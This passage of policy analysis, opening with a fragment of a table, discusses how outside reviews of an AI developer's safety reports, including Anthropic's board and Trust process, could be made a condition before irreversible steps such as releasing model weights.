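| Government power to block training, as Amodei proposes | The government, by not using it | Stop a decision |

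Most of these procedures can only expose a decision to scrutiny. That may be enough when the company can reverse the decision and somebody will press it to do so. It is not enough for an irreversible decision such as publishing a model's weights, which a critical review a month later cannot undo.

A review can stop such a decision if the developer makes the review a condition for going ahead. Anthropic now sends a report to its outside reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and Trust, and asks for the reviewers' comments within 30 days. It may later require the review to finish before the board and Trust consider the report. If Anthropic also promised not to take any irreversible step until the review was public, the reviewers would not need a veto. The board would still decide, but staff, customers and officials could object before the step was taken. The reviewers' deadline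 would prevent an endless delay, and if they missed it, the Trust could decide whether to wait longer.

If the board could remove such a condition after a consultation, it could do so just when a review seemed likely to be unfavorable. Removing the condition, or the Trust's power to request a review, should therefore require the Trust's consent. Anthropic could still change its thresholds by the ordinary process, so it would not have to keep a mistaken threshold to protect the review.
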